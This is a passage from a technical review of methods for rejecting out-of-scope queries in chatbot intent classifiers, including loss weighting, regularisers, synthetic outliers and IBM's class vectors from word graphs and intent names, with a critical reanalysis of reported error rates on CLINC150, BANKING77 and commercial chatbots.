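Here $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the losses on in-scope and out-of-scope training messages. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 1, which treats both losses equally. After each pass through the training data, the software measures the false acceptance rate on a separate development set. If the rate is above the limit, $\lambda$ goes up by a step, initially 0.1, so mistakes on out-of-scope messages count for more. Otherwise, $\lambda$ goes down by the same step, so supported messages regain some weight. The step halves each time the rate comes back within the limit, so $\lambda$ settles.

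For the final comparison, Kim and Kim also set a threshold so that every classifier had the same false acceptance rate on the test data. A developer could not do this in advance, but it makes for a fair comparison. The accuracy they report appears to count out-of-scope messages as well. The test set had about 112,000 in-scope and 21,000 out-of-scope messages, so it is possible to take the out-of-scope part out again:

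| Classifier | FAR | Reported accuracy | Implied in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.75% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Threshold alone | 5% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| Adjusted weight in training, then threshold | 5% | 90.3% | 89.4% |

Halving the false acceptance rate lowered in-scope accuracy by about 4.2 points when only the threshold was adjusted, and by about 1.8 points when training also targeted the lower rate. Both classifiers accept the same share of out-of-scope messages, so this is unusually direct evidence that training can reduce the accuracy lost to rejection.

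The pattern was similar on a harder task, which used 1,500 third-party Alexa skills instead of the 21 domains. With no limit on the false acceptance rate, the reported accuracy was 80.7% and the false acceptance rate was 3.6%. Limiting that rate to 1% lowered accuracy to 74.1% with the threshold alone and 76.7% with the adjusted weight.

Using one network for both rejection and classification also helped. Separate networks had a reported accuracy of 83.7% on the 21 domains at the 5% limit, 4.6 points below the shared network with a threshold alone. These are older recurrent networks, and the size of the gain may differ with a modern encoder.

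### A regulariser that needs no out-of-scope examples

Whereas Kim and Kim trained on hundreds of thousands of out-of-scope messages, Shen and colleagues used none. Shen and colleagues changed the classifier's last layer, which ordinarily computes a list of raw scores $f_c$, one per intent. Their version also computes a single number $f_d$, meant to represent whether the query is in scope, and trains on the ratio $f_c / f_d$. Because every training message is in scope, an additional loss pushes $f_d$ upwards. At test time, the software calculates the confidence score from $f_c$ alone. The division during training is meant to do some of the fitting that would otherwise make $f_c$ overconfident.

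The table gives their results on CLINC150, with the highest softmax probability as the confidence score.

| Classifier | In-scope accuracy, no rejection | EER | FAR when FRR is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 96.19% | 11.31% | 21.98% |
| BERT, regularised | 96.66% | 8.50% | 12.85% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 96.82% | 10.81% | 22.35% |
| RoBERTa, regularised | 97.15% | 8.35% | 11.76% |

Both in-scope classification and out-of-scope rejection improved. The in-scope gains were small, about 21 and 15 more queries classified correctly out of 4,500, but they were averages over ten training runs and were statistically significant. In-scope accuracy also rose on the paper's other three datasets.

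The paper does not report accuracy at a rejection threshold. If 5% of in-scope queries were rejected, ordinary BERT would correctly handle between 91.2% and 95.0% of all in-scope queries, and regularised BERT between 91.7% and 95.0%. The regularised classifier probably does better, but the published figures don't rule out the reverse.

Much of the improvement in rejection was also possible without retraining. When Shen and colleagues kept the ordinary BERT classifier and scored queries by summing Mahalanobis distances from several of its layers, the false acceptance rate at a 5% false rejection rate fell from 21.98% to 10.18%. Adding regularised training lowered it only slightly more, to 10.12%, but for RoBERTa it lowered the rate from 9.53% to 7.63%. A new scoring rule doesn't change which intent the classifier predicts, so it can't reduce accuracy measured without rejection, but it can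 change which correctly classified queries the chatbot rejects.

### Teaching the classifier to be unsure

Yilmaz and Toraman used out-of-scope examples in training, teaching the classifier to give all intents equal probabilities on them. They also tested whether this made the classifier worse at sorting supported queries. The table compares an ordinary BERT classifier with one version of their method, which uses cross-entropy as the training loss. Both score queries for rejection by how far the predicted probabilities are from equal. The last two columns give the share of in-scope queries a chatbot must wrongly reject to catch 90% of out-of-scope ones.

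| Dataset | In-scope F1, ordinary | In-scope F1, new training | FRR at 10% FAR, ordinary | FRR at 10% FAR, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (insurance) | 80.7% | 86.4% | 21.4% | 7.3% |
| BANKING77 | 84.9% | 91.0% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| CLINC150 | 95.7% | 96.4% | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| HWU64 (general assistant) | 82.0% | 82.3% | 52.5% | 31.7% |
| SNIPS | 98.1% | 97.8% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| TOP (navigation) | 98.6% | 98.3% | 53.0% | 6.3% |

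In-scope F1 rose on four datasets and fell by about 0.3 points on the two where it was already above 98%. The tradeoff looks excellent on TOP, where the false rejection rate fell from 53% to about 6%.

I would not read too much into the biggest in-scope gains, though.

 

The ordinary classifier's 84.9% on BANKING77 is low. Casanueva and colleagues reached 93.36% accuracy on the same dataset with the full training set and much simpler training. F1 and accuracy are not quite the same measure, but a gap of more than eight points suggests a weak baseline, and a weak classifier has more room to improve with almost any additional training signal. On CLINC150, where the baseline was strong, the gain was 0.7 points.

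The out-of-scope queries for BANKING77 were also easy to recognize. Yilmaz and Toraman took them from CLINC150's collected queries and Wikipedia sentences, most of which have nothing to do with banking, and used examples from the same sources in training. A false rejection rate of 1% under those conditions is weak evidence of what the rate would be if the out-of-scope queries asked for unsupported banking services.

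### Artificial outliers, and scores that hide the cost

Developers without out-of-scope examples can make their own. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, describe a system called DETER that does this by mixing the embeddings of two messages from different intents:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta\, h_a + (1-\theta)\, h_b$$

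with $\theta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. About 500 of these mixtures, plus about 500 questions from a general question-answering dataset, train an extra class. DETER then applies a threshold of 0.7 as well, so a supported query can fail in two ways, by losing to the extra class or by scoring too low. The two sentence encoders stay fixed during this stage, which leaves only about 1.5 million numbers to train. DROID, the 2025 system from Rashwan and colleagues, is an extended version of the same design.

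The table gives F1 scores on CLINC150 with 75% of the intents kept. It also includes the adaptive decision boundary of Zhang, Xu and Lin and a 2026 method from *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*.

| Method | F1, supported intents | F1, out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 83.65% | 63.86% |
| Adaptive decision boundary | 88.97% | 84.85% |
| DETER | 92.15% | 92.51% |
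| DROID | 93.20% | 92.52% |
| Multi-cluster boundary | 66.32% | 87.10% |

DETER and DROID are well ahead on both F1 scores, but these scores aren't enough to work out how many supported queries they wrongly rejected. The test has 3,360 in-scope and 2,340 out-of-scope queries. DROID's out-of-scope F1 of 92.52% could mean anything from no false rejections, if all its errors were false acceptances, to about 378, or 11.3% of in-scope queries, if it caught every out-of-scope query. Its F1 of 93.20% for supported intents doesn't rule out the higher figure, because a classifier that rejected 11.3% of in-scope queries and made no other mistakes would have an F1 of about 94%.

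DETER's classifier may also have learned during training which intents to reject in the test. Zawbaa and colleagues write that they used "unselected intents and synthetic outliers" as out-of-scope examples during training and validation, and the unselected intents are the ones held out for the test. DROID's test may have the same problem. Rashwan and colleagues describe its training outliers as mixtures and general questions, but their table of dataset sizes also lists messages from the held-out intents as unknown training data, so it is unclear whether the system learned from them.

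Both systems also tuned one of their encoders on unlabelled CLINC150 text, which made a large difference even on another dataset. On BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents kept, replacing DETER's tuned encoder with an untuned one lowered F1 from 87.5% to 65.6% on supported intents and from 97.9% to 89.8% on out-of-scope queries. The artificial outliers therefore don't account for all of the results.

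The multi-cluster method more clearly hurts performance on supported intents. Its out-of-scope F1 is higher than the adaptive boundary's, but its F1 on supported intents is more than 22 points lower. The paper attributes this to the language models that sort queries after the filter accepts them, and suggests replacing them. The filter is probably part of the problem too. It divides each intent into two clusters and, on CLINC150, sets each cluster's boundary at the average distance from the centre plus half a standard deviation. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of the training messages lie outside their own cluster's boundary. Some of them may fall within another cluster's boundary, but the chatbot rejects the rest.

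F1 on supported intents can also make a classifier that hardly rejects anything look better than it is. *OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on measuring recognition of unknown classes, points out that this kind of score reflects unknown inputs only through the errors they cause in the known classes. On BANKING77 with 75% of the intents kept, the highest-probability rule had an F1 of 85.0% on supported intents, just 1.4 points below the adaptive boundary, but its out-of-scope F1 was 46.1%, compared with 67.3% for the adaptive boundary.

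### The latest scores

When classifiers are tested only on supported queries, their accuracy leaves little room for improvement. In *DeepOpen*, Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026) combine four classifiers and report 98.02% accuracy on CLINC150's 150 intents, or 4,411 of 4,500 queries. On BANKING77 they report 94.12%, the best of three training runs that averaged 94.04%. They note that this average was only 0.04 points above their earlier model's result, well within the margin of error.

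In 2019, BERT classified 96.9% of the same CLINC150 queries correctly and got about 140 wrong, while the 2026 system got 89 wrong. Rejection with a standard extra class has not improved in the same way, as the 2026 RoBERTa result shows. Löwe and Silcock report better figures for a classifier they gave a written description of the "out of scope" option. It rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones, a false rejection rate of 2.1%.

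### Does a better classifier also reject better?

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) tested image classifiers with a range of network designs and found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on known classes and the ability to detect unknown ones, although one might expect a very close fit to the known classes to hurt detection. If the same held for chatbots, developers could expect better rejection just from training a more accurate intent classifier.

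In Larson and colleagues' threshold results, classifiers with higher in-scope accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-scope recall. BERT ranked first on both measures and the MLP second. Across all seven classifiers, the correlation between the two measures works out to 0.94.

The correlation is weaker with the extra class, at 0.66. BERT still had the highest in-scope accuracy, at 96.9%, but its out-of-scope recall was 40.3%, below the MLP's 47.4% and Rasa's 45.3%. With 250 out-of-scope examples, BERT's recall passed the MLP's but stayed below Rasa's, although Rasa's in-scope accuracy was almost six points lower. The correlation may be weaker because a threshold relies on what the classifier has learned about supported intents, while an extra class has to be learned from a small number of unrelated examples, but seven classifiers are too few to be sure. The classifiers also rejected different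 shares of in-scope queries, so Rasa's recall may be higher partly because it rejects queries more readily.

When the same encoder is trained in different ways, in-scope accuracy and rejection don't always improve together. Yilmaz and Toraman retested Shen and colleagues' regulariser, with a small modification, on six datasets. In-scope F1 rose on five and stayed the same on SNIPS. AUROC rose on four, stayed the same on HWU64, and fell from 95.5% to 93.6% on SNIPS. They also tested a margin loss, which pulls each intent's messages closer together. On HWU64 it raised AUROC from 79.3% to 84.3% but barely changed in-scope F1. On SNIPS it lowered AUROC by ten points and F1 by only 0.3. Shen and colleagues note that Generalized ODIN, which rejects much better than a plain softmax threshold, slightly increases classification errors.

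More training data does not guarantee better rejection either, as the near-query tests by Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues showed.

The evidence on replacing the one-hot labels is also mixed. *Using Meta-Knowledge Mined from Identifiers to Improve Intent Recognition in Neuro-Symbolic Algorithms* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Pinhanez and colleagues, reports that on CLINC150 the new methods whose in-scope error rate stayed closest to the softmax baseline tended to have better equal error and false acceptance rates. On the telecom chatbot, the new methods classified supported queries less accurately than the baseline and had no better equal error rates.

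But in its test on 200 professional chatbots, the best of the new methods reduced the false acceptance rate by at least 5% in 56% of the chatbots and raised the in-scope error rate by more than 5% in 74%. These two groups must overlap, so in at least about 30% of the chatbots, the classifier accepted fewer unsupported queries but made more errors on supported ones.

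## Replacing intent labels with vectors built from words and names

One-hot labels make every pair of intents equally different. Between 2020 and 2022, a team at IBM Research in Brazil replaced them with class vectors, lists of numbers that place related intents close together. In *Improving Out-of-Scope Detection in Intent Classification by Using Embeddings*, Cavalin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) built the vectors from words that the intents' training examples have in common. Pinhanez and colleagues built them from the names developers gave their intents. Both papers report large reductions in false acceptances, but a stricter threshold could account for much of the reduction.

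### From a graph to a set of vectors

The team adapted a method for looking up a term from its description. Kartsaklis, Pilehvar and Collier (2018), in *Mapping Text to Knowledge Graph Entities using Multi-Sense LSTMs*, wanted to match descriptions such as "Device that detects planets" to entries such as telescope. Most entries in their data had only one description, which was too little to train an ordinary classifier, so they gave each entry a vector and trained a network to turn a description into the right entry's vector. They also added ordinary words to the graph to connect entries. In a medical database, for example, the word "inability" connected insomnia with alexia, the inability to read, although the two were far apart in the database's hierarchy.

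Cavalin and colleagues apply this to a chatbot as follows:

1. Make a node for each intent and for each word in the training examples, and connect every intent to its words.
2. Turn each intent's node into a vector.
3. Train a network to map each training message to the vector of its intent.
4. For a new message, compute the network's output and find the nearest intent vector.
5. Reject the message if the similarity between the two falls below a threshold.

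None of these steps needs out-of-scope examples, although a developer may still want some for choosing the threshold.

The second step uses an algorithm called DeepWalk, which Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, developed for social networks. The software starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that one, and so on. It treats the resulting list of nodes as a sentence and each node as a word, then applies a technique that learns word vectors from text. If $v_i$ is the node at position $i$ of a walk and $\Phi(v_i)$ is its vector, the software adjusts the vectors to minimise

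$$-\sum_{0<|j-i|\le w} \log \Pr\big(v_j \mid \Phi(v_i)\big)$$

so that each vector becomes good at predicting the nodes within $w$ steps on either side. Two nodes with similar neighbours have to make similar predictions and therefore end up with similar vectors. Cavalin and colleagues used walks of 20 nodes and vectors of 150 numbers.

For the third step, they minimise the average squared distance between the network's output $f(x_i)$ for each of the $N$ training messages and the vector $r_{y_i}$ of its intent:

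$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - r_{y_i} \rVert^2$$

The confidence score is the dot product $f(x)\cdot r_k$, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. If the intent vectors have equal length, the nearest intent also has the highest dot product. DeepWalk doesn't guarantee equal lengths, and longer vectors tend to produce larger dot products, so a single threshold could be easier to pass for some intents than for others unless the developer rescales the vectors to the same length.

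### A small banking graph

Suppose a bank's chatbot has three intents, whose examples contain these words once "my", "the" and the like have been left out:

| Intent | Words in its examples |
|---|---|
| Lost card | lost, card |
| Blocked card | blocked, card, account |
| Transfer | transfer, money, account |

A walk that starts at the lost card intent goes to "lost" or "card" with equal probability. From "lost" it can only return to lost card. From "card" it goes to lost card or blocked card, again with equal probability. After two steps, the walk is at lost card 75% of the time and at blocked card 25% of the time. It needs at least four steps to reach the transfer intent, through "card", blocked card and "account", and the chance of being there after exactly four is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 4%. Lost card therefore appears near blocked card in many more walks than it does near transfer.

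DeepWalk might then produce the vectors (1, 0) for lost card, (0.8, 0.6) for blocked card and (0, 1) for transfer. These numbers and the network outputs below are invented. The threshold is 0.7.

| Query | Supported? | Network's output | Lost card | Blocked card | Transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't find my card" | Yes | (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.10 | Accepted |
| "my card is gone, please block it" | Yes | (0.92, 0.24) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.24 | Accepted |
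| "what is your mortgage rate" | No | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Rejected |
| "can my son have a card too" | No | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.30 | Wrongly accepted |

The vectors can prevent some false rejections when the candidate intents are related, but can cause odd mistakes when they are not. A network trained on squared distance tends to output an average of the plausible intents' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the second query has a 60% chance of being about a lost card and a 40% chance of being about a blocked one, the average is (0.92, 0.24), which is close to both. Softmax would give the top intent 60%, so a 70% threshold would reject a query that the chatbot supports. If the same 60:40 split were between lost card and transfer, the output would be (0.6, 0.4). The best match would then be blocked card, with a similarity of 0.72, although that intent fits neither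 reading of the query.

Related intents also become easier to confuse. The vectors for lost card and blocked card are 0.63 apart, so an error of 0.32 directly toward the wrong vector is enough to bring the output closer to it. One-hot labels are always 1.41 apart, so the same mistake takes an error of 0.71. This may be one reason class vectors often raised the in-scope error rate (ISER).

### The 2020 results on CLINC150

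Cavalin and colleagues tested the word graph with four ways of representing a message: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a message word by word; BERT; word counts weighted by how distinctive each word is (TF-IDF); and an average of ready-made word vectors. They trained on 18,000 in-scope queries from CLINC150 and tested on another 4,500 in-scope queries and the 1,000 collected out-of-scope queries. Each cell gives the softmax result, then the word-graph result, in percent.

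| Representation | EER | FAR | FRR | ISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 13.4 → 11.7 | 23.7 → 20.8 | 16.4 → 11.9 | 12.2 → 8.4 |
| BERT | 12.8 → 9.8 | 35.3 → 9.9 | 10.1 → 12.4 | 6.7 → 7.4 |
| TF-IDF | 13.7 → 19.2 | 17.7 → 29.5 | 17.3 → 26.4 | 11.7 → 24.2 |
| Averaged word vectors | 18.0 → 31.7 | 22.8 → 29.1 | 22.8 → 34.3 | 18.1 → 58.2 |

The word graph improved all four rates with the LSTM but worsened them with TF-IDF and averaged word vectors. With averaged vectors, the classifier picked the wrong intent for more than half of the supported queries. Cavalin and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sentence representation good enough to keep the ISER close to softmax's.

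The paper emphasises its result for BERT. The false acceptance rate (FAR) fell by 25.4 points, so the chatbot caught 254 more of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries. The false rejection rate (FRR) rose by 2.3 points, so the chatbot turned away about 104 more supported queries. When nothing was rejected, about 32 more supported queries got the wrong intent.

The paper doesn't report in-scope accuracy with rejection, but the limits derived earlier put it between 83.2% and 89.9% for ordinary BERT and between 80.2% and 87.6% with the word graph. The word graph probably lowers this accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so a drop isn't certain. If each classifier rejected half of the queries it would have misclassified, accuracy would be 86.6% for ordinary BERT and 83.9% with the word graph.

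### How much of the gain is a stricter threshold?

The FAR and the FRR should both be close to the equal error rate (EER) at the threshold that defines it. Ordinary BERT has an EER of 12.8% but a FAR of 35.3% and an FRR of 10.1%, so the FAR and FRR appear to come from a different, more lenient threshold. Cavalin and colleagues mention setting the threshold on a validation set, and they may have chosen this one that way.

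If the reported EER is right, ordinary BERT could have accepted 12.8% of out-of-scope queries while rejecting 12.8% of in-scope ones. With the word graph, BERT accepted 9.9% and rejected 12.4%. The word graph therefore lowered the FAR by about 3 points at nearly the same FRR. Raising the threshold on ordinary BERT would have achieved the other 22.5 points of the published drop.

That comparison relies on an EER that may be unreliable, because other rows of the table are inconsistent. Moving a threshold raises one error rate and lowers the other, so on the same test data the FAR and the FRR cannot both be above the EER. Yet both are above it in six of the eight results. For softmax with the LSTM, they are 23.7% and 16.4%, against an EER of 13.4%. The EERs may come from other data or another training run. Ordinary BERT is one of the two results without this inconsistency, but its figures imply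 that rejecting 2.7% more of the supported queries would have stopped 22.5% of the unsupported ones, which is a surprisingly large improvement.

The baseline was also weak. Shen and colleagues' ordinary BERT, from the previous section, had an ISER of 3.8% and a FAR of 22.0% when it rejected only 5% of in-scope queries. Their regularised version kept one-hot labels and reached an EER of 8.5%, lower than the 9.8% for BERT with a word graph.

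### The "previous best" of 41.1%

Cavalin and colleagues say that their FAR of 9.9% is 31.2 points lower than the best earlier result without out-of-scope training examples, 41.1%. The earlier figure comes from the recall that Larson and colleagues reported for BERT with a threshold, which caught 58.9% of out-of-scope queries when trained on only 50 queries per intent. With the full 100 per intent, it caught 52.3%, for a FAR of 47.7%. This is the closer comparison, because Cavalin and colleagues trained on 120 per intent, and it makes their improvement 37.8 points.

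In both settings, however, Larson and colleagues' classifier accepted and correctly classified 96.2% of supported queries, so it rejected at most 3.8%. BERT with the word graph rejected 12.4%, so it handled at most 87.6% correctly. It wrongly accepted 378 fewer of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries than Larson and colleagues' classifier did in the full setting, but it also correctly handled at least 387 fewer of the 4,500 supported queries.

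These two points don't show which classifier is better. Larson and colleagues chose a threshold that protected in-scope accuracy, and a stricter one would have given their BERT a much lower FAR too.

### A repeat with a newer encoder

Pinhanez and Cavalin tested the word graph again in 2022 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, on CLINC150 and the three HINT3 datasets of real customer messages. Each cell again gives the softmax result, then the word graph result, in percent.

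| Dataset | EER | FAR | ISER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 16.5 → 10.0 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| SOFMattress | 25.9 → 23.7 | 27.8 → 27.1 | 19.8 → 21.3 |
| Curekart | 47.4 → 44.7 | 52.2 → 50.6 | 13.5 → 16.3 |
| Powerplay11 | 38.1 → 31.8 | 39.9 → 32.3 | 33.7 → 37.9 |

The CLINC150 result is better evidence for the word graph than the 2020 result. The EER fell by 2.8 points, about as much as it had with BERT, and the classifier sorted supported queries at least as well as before. The FAR again fell further than the EER, but without the FRR it is unclear how much of the extra drop came from the threshold.

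On each HINT3 dataset, the EER fell and the ISER rose. The rise amounts to about 3 more misclassified messages for the mattress seller, 13 for Curekart and 12 for Powerplay11. These differences are small and come from a single training run per method, so any one of them could be due to chance. Even after the improvement, the Curekart chatbot would have to turn away almost 45% of supported messages to keep its FAR at that level, which is too many for practical use.

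### A Brazilian bank and 40 other chatbots

The word graph's clearest success was on the Brazilian bank's chatbot. The table gives the averages, in percent, that Cavalin and colleagues report over five draws of held-out intents.

| Representation | EER | FAR | FRR | ISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 25.7 → 19.2 | 32.2 → 20.6 | 32.0 → 22.2 | 17.5 → 9.5 |
| BERT | 24.6 → 22.2 | 29.2 → 23.0 | 33.4 → 28.2 | 17.9 → 17.2 |

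All four rates fell for both. With the LSTM, the limits on in-scope accuracy with rejection are 50.5% to 68.0% for softmax and 68.3% to 77.8% for the word graph. These ranges don't overlap, so on average the chatbot handled more supported messages correctly with the word graph. It also accepted fewer unsupported ones, and a stricter threshold can't achieve both. The ranges are only 0.3 points apart and there were only five draws, but the true difference is probably much larger than that minimum.

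One plausible explanation is that intents with very few examples benefit from words they share with larger intents. The paper doesn't test this, and BERT's ISER hardly changed on the same data. The ISER again got worse for TF-IDF (from 43.8% to 53.3%) and averaged word vectors (from 48.5% to 65.0%).

Cavalin and colleagues then tried 40 datasets from a commercial chatbot platform, 20 in English and 20 in Brazilian Portuguese, with between 6 and 966 intents. About 20% of the messages in each were out-of-scope. These are the mean rates:

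| Classifier | Language | EER | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Both | 26.7% → 24.0% | 33.8% → 26.6% |
| BERT | English | 26.5% → 25.5% | 34.5% → 30.2% |
| BERT | Portuguese | 28.6% → 29.3% | 38.8% → 30.1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in EER for BERT in Portuguese. However, the significance test treats the 40 datasets as independent, and many look like versions of the same chatbot, so the number of independent chatbots is probably well below 40. Two of the Portuguese datasets each have 22,426 messages, 468 intents and a median of 13 messages per intent, and another two each have 23,215 messages and 530 intents. Six of the English datasets have 75 or 76 intents and between about 12,300 and 13,100 messages.

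In Portuguese, the word graph also raised BERT's ISER from 32% to 37%. Cavalin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes BERT quite a bit worse at sorting supported messages, but they point to the large fall in the FRR and expect the method to perform better overall once someone closes the five-point gap. The fall in the FRR is weaker evidence than it looks. If a classifier's EER stays about the same while its FRR drops by 8.7 points, the most likely reason is a more lenient threshold, which would also let in more out-of-scope messages. The paper doesn't report the FAR for these datasets, which would show whether this happened.

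In-scope accuracy with rejection could be anywhere from 29.2% to 61.2% for ordinary BERT and from 32.9% to 63.0% with the word graph, so these limits also don't show whether the word graph improved accuracy. With the word graph, the chatbot turned away fewer customers, but it may have sent many of the additional ones it accepted to the wrong intent.

### Vectors from the names of intents

Word graphs mostly contain information that is already in the training examples. Pinhanez and colleagues looked for information that the examples lack and found some in the intents' names. IBM's Watson Assistant, a platform for building chatbots, offers ready-made intents for utility companies with names such as "Utilities_Report_Outage", "Utilities_Report_Usage", "Utilities_Start_Service" and "Utilities_Stop_Service". The parts of these names form a rough taxonomy, in which two intents are about reporting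 something and two are about service.

Many developers name their own intents this way. *Using Meta-Knowledge Mined from Identifiers to Improve Intent Recognition in Neuro-Symbolic Algorithms* describes a four-day workshop in which four expert developers said they did so deliberately, partly to help colleagues find their way around. The paper also covers 3,840 English-language chatbots on a commercial platform. In almost 52% of them, more than half of the intent names fitted into a taxonomy of this kind. The practice was more common in chatbots with many intents.

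Developers may separate the parts of an intent's name with underscores, full stops, dashes or capital letters. To extract the taxonomy, the software tries each separator and keeps the one that makes the sequence of parts most predictable. It then splits the names and links each part to the next. The graph connects every intent to the parts of its name and to pairs of consecutive parts, which preserve some of the word order.

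Pinhanez and colleagues compared three ways of turning this graph into class vectors:

- DeepWalk uses only the connections. It would produce the same vectors if someone replaced every word in the names with a meaningless code.
- A second method takes random walks from the intent's node, passes them through the Universal Sentence Encoder and averages the results, so the meanings of the words count too.
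- A third method treats the whole name as a short sentence and passes it to a convolutional network designed to produce embeddings of intent names.

All three depend on what developers put in the names. "Start service" and "stop service" share most of their parts, so DeepWalk will probably give them similar vectors, even though mistaking one for the other would do the opposite of what the customer asked. Gautam, Parameswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Class Name Guided Out-of-Scope Intent Classification*, also use the meaning of intent names to detect out-of-scope queries.

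### Success on CLINC150 and failure in telecoms

Pinhanez and colleagues first tested the three methods on CLINC150 and on the telecom company's customer service bot, with some intents held out. They wrote the taxonomies for both by hand so that errors in automatic extraction would not affect the results. In CLINC150, for example, "freeze account" became "block account", and "text" became "text person".

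On CLINC150, all three methods lowered the FAR considerably and the EER slightly when combined with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Only one of the six combinations of encoder and method improved the ISER.

On the telecom bot, the ISER got worse and the EER did not improve. Two of the methods seemed to lower the FAR, but the results varied so much between draws that the difference could be chance. Pinhanez and colleagues suspect that class vectors stop helping with rejection once they make the classifier too much worse at sorting supported messages. The 2020 results with TF-IDF and averaged word vectors fit this explanation.

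The contrast surprised the researchers, since the two datasets and their taxonomies seemed similar. The telecom bot had about 35 training messages per intent, compared with 120 in CLINC150, which may have made its vectors harder to learn. The researchers wrote the bot's taxonomy themselves, so an untidy taxonomy can't be the explanation.

### Two hundred professional chatbots

The mixed results led the team to test a random sample of 200 English-language chatbots from the commercial platform, this time with automatically extracted taxonomies. They split each chatbot's messages into training and test sets 20 times and averaged the error rates. The third method, which treats the name as a sentence, did best:

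| Measure | Chatbots where it fell | Chatbots where it fell by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | 67% | 39% |
| EER | 41% | 10% |
| ISER | about 16% | not given |

If the class vectors made no difference, each rate would fall in about 100 of the 200 chatbots by chance, give or take 7. The FAR fell in about 134, far more than chance would explain. The EER fell in only about 82, so it stayed the same or got worse in most chatbots. The ISER fell in about 32.

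So in at least 26% of the chatbots, the FAR fell but the EER did not. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't report the FRR, so readers can't check whether that happened. In at least 51% of the chatbots, the FAR fell but the ISER did not, so those chatbots had no improvement in sorting supported messages to offset any extra rejections.

The other two methods caused more errors on supported messages. In the earlier version of the paper, which used a differently filtered sample of 200 chatbots, the DeepWalk vectors increased the ISER by more than 5% of its original value in 96% of the chatbots, and the third method did so in 74%. The EER increased by more than 5% in 68% and 55% of them, respectively. That version also gives results for whichever of the three methods did best on each chatbot. These look better, with the FAR at least 10% lower in 71% of chatbots,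 but the best method was chosen using the test data, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

Pinhanez and colleagues argue that the full sample includes many half-finished chatbots, so they picked out the 18 most developed ones. These had at least 32 intents, an average of at least 25 examples per intent, and names that fitted the taxonomy for at least 70% of the intents. The FAR fell in 83% of these chatbots, and by more than 5 points in 77%. The EER fell in half of them or slightly more.

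With so few chatbots, a result of 15 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 94%, which includes the 67% found in the whole sample. The improvements of more than 5 points are harder to attribute to chance, since they were about twice as common as in the whole sample. But it isn't clear that better taxonomies were responsible. The selected chatbots also had more training examples, and among all the chatbots Pinhanez and colleagues found no clear correlation between the benefit and the taxonomy's depth, its number of concepts or the share of names that fitted it.

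### One model to reject and another to classify

Pinhanez and colleagues accept that the improvement in rejection didn't carry over to classification, so they propose separating the two jobs. A model with class vectors would decide whether to reject a message, and an ordinary softmax classifier would choose the intent for the messages that remain. They recommend this for about 60% of the chatbots in their sample, and would let the class-vector model also choose the intent only where it does so better than softmax. A year later, Pinhanez and Cavalin went further and proposed treating classification with and without rejection as separate problems that need different methods.

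Larson and colleagues also put a filter in front of their intent classifier, but this one is trained only on supported messages. It adds little computing time if it shares the same unmodified encoder with the classifier, because the software then computes each message's embedding only once.

Choosing the intent with a softmax classifier undoes the class vectors' damage to the ISER, but the class-vector model still decides which supported messages to reject. The earlier limits on in-scope accuracy with rejection still apply, using the class-vector model's FRR and the softmax classifier's ISER. For BERT on CLINC150 in 2020, they are 80.9% and 87.6%, compared with 80.2% and 87.6% when the word-graph model handled both classification and rejection. The softmax classifier hardly helps here because most of the loss comes from rejection. For the Portuguese chatbots, the range rises from 32.9–63.0%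 to 37.9–68.0%, so adding a softmax classifier makes most sense where class vectors have badly hurt classification.

Splitting the jobs between two models also lowers the share of supported queries the chatbot handles correctly. When one model does both, many of the supported messages it rejects are ones it would have misclassified anyway. In the invented example used earlier to explain the error rates, the classifier handled 87% of 1,000 supported queries correctly. It rejected 100, and its best guess was wrong for 40 of those. If a separate model rejected 100 supported queries without regard to which ones the classifier gets wrong, only about 7 of them would be misclassifications, and the chatbot would handle 83.7% correctly. The loss should be smaller with real models, because both would probably misjudge many of the same messages.

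The IBM team proposed the combination but did not report a test of it. A developer could test it by holding out some intents, setting the old and new systems to the same false rejection rate, and comparing their false acceptances and in-scope accuracy. According to *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, earlier comparisons found that large language models still performed worse than BERT-type classifiers when there was plenty of training data. That is a reason to keep a trained classifier for choosing the intent, even if another model rejects out-of-scope queries.

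## Random class vectors and the source of the gains

The class vectors in the previous section came from the words in an intent's examples or from its name. Pinhanez and Cavalin suspected that the words contributed little, so in 2022 they tried vectors of random numbers. With the best of these, the chatbot accepted far fewer out-of-scope queries than with softmax. They concluded that the gains probably come from dense vectors, which can have a value in every position instead of a single 1, and not from knowledge about the intents. But on average, their random vectors did no better than one-hot labels when both used distance to reject queries, which suggests that the gains have a different source.

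### Labels without meaning

Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, had already trained classifiers to output word embeddings instead of one-hot labels. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer found the choice of word embeddings arbitrary and asked why other vectors would not work. Another thought it dangerous to improve rejection while losing accuracy on the known classes.

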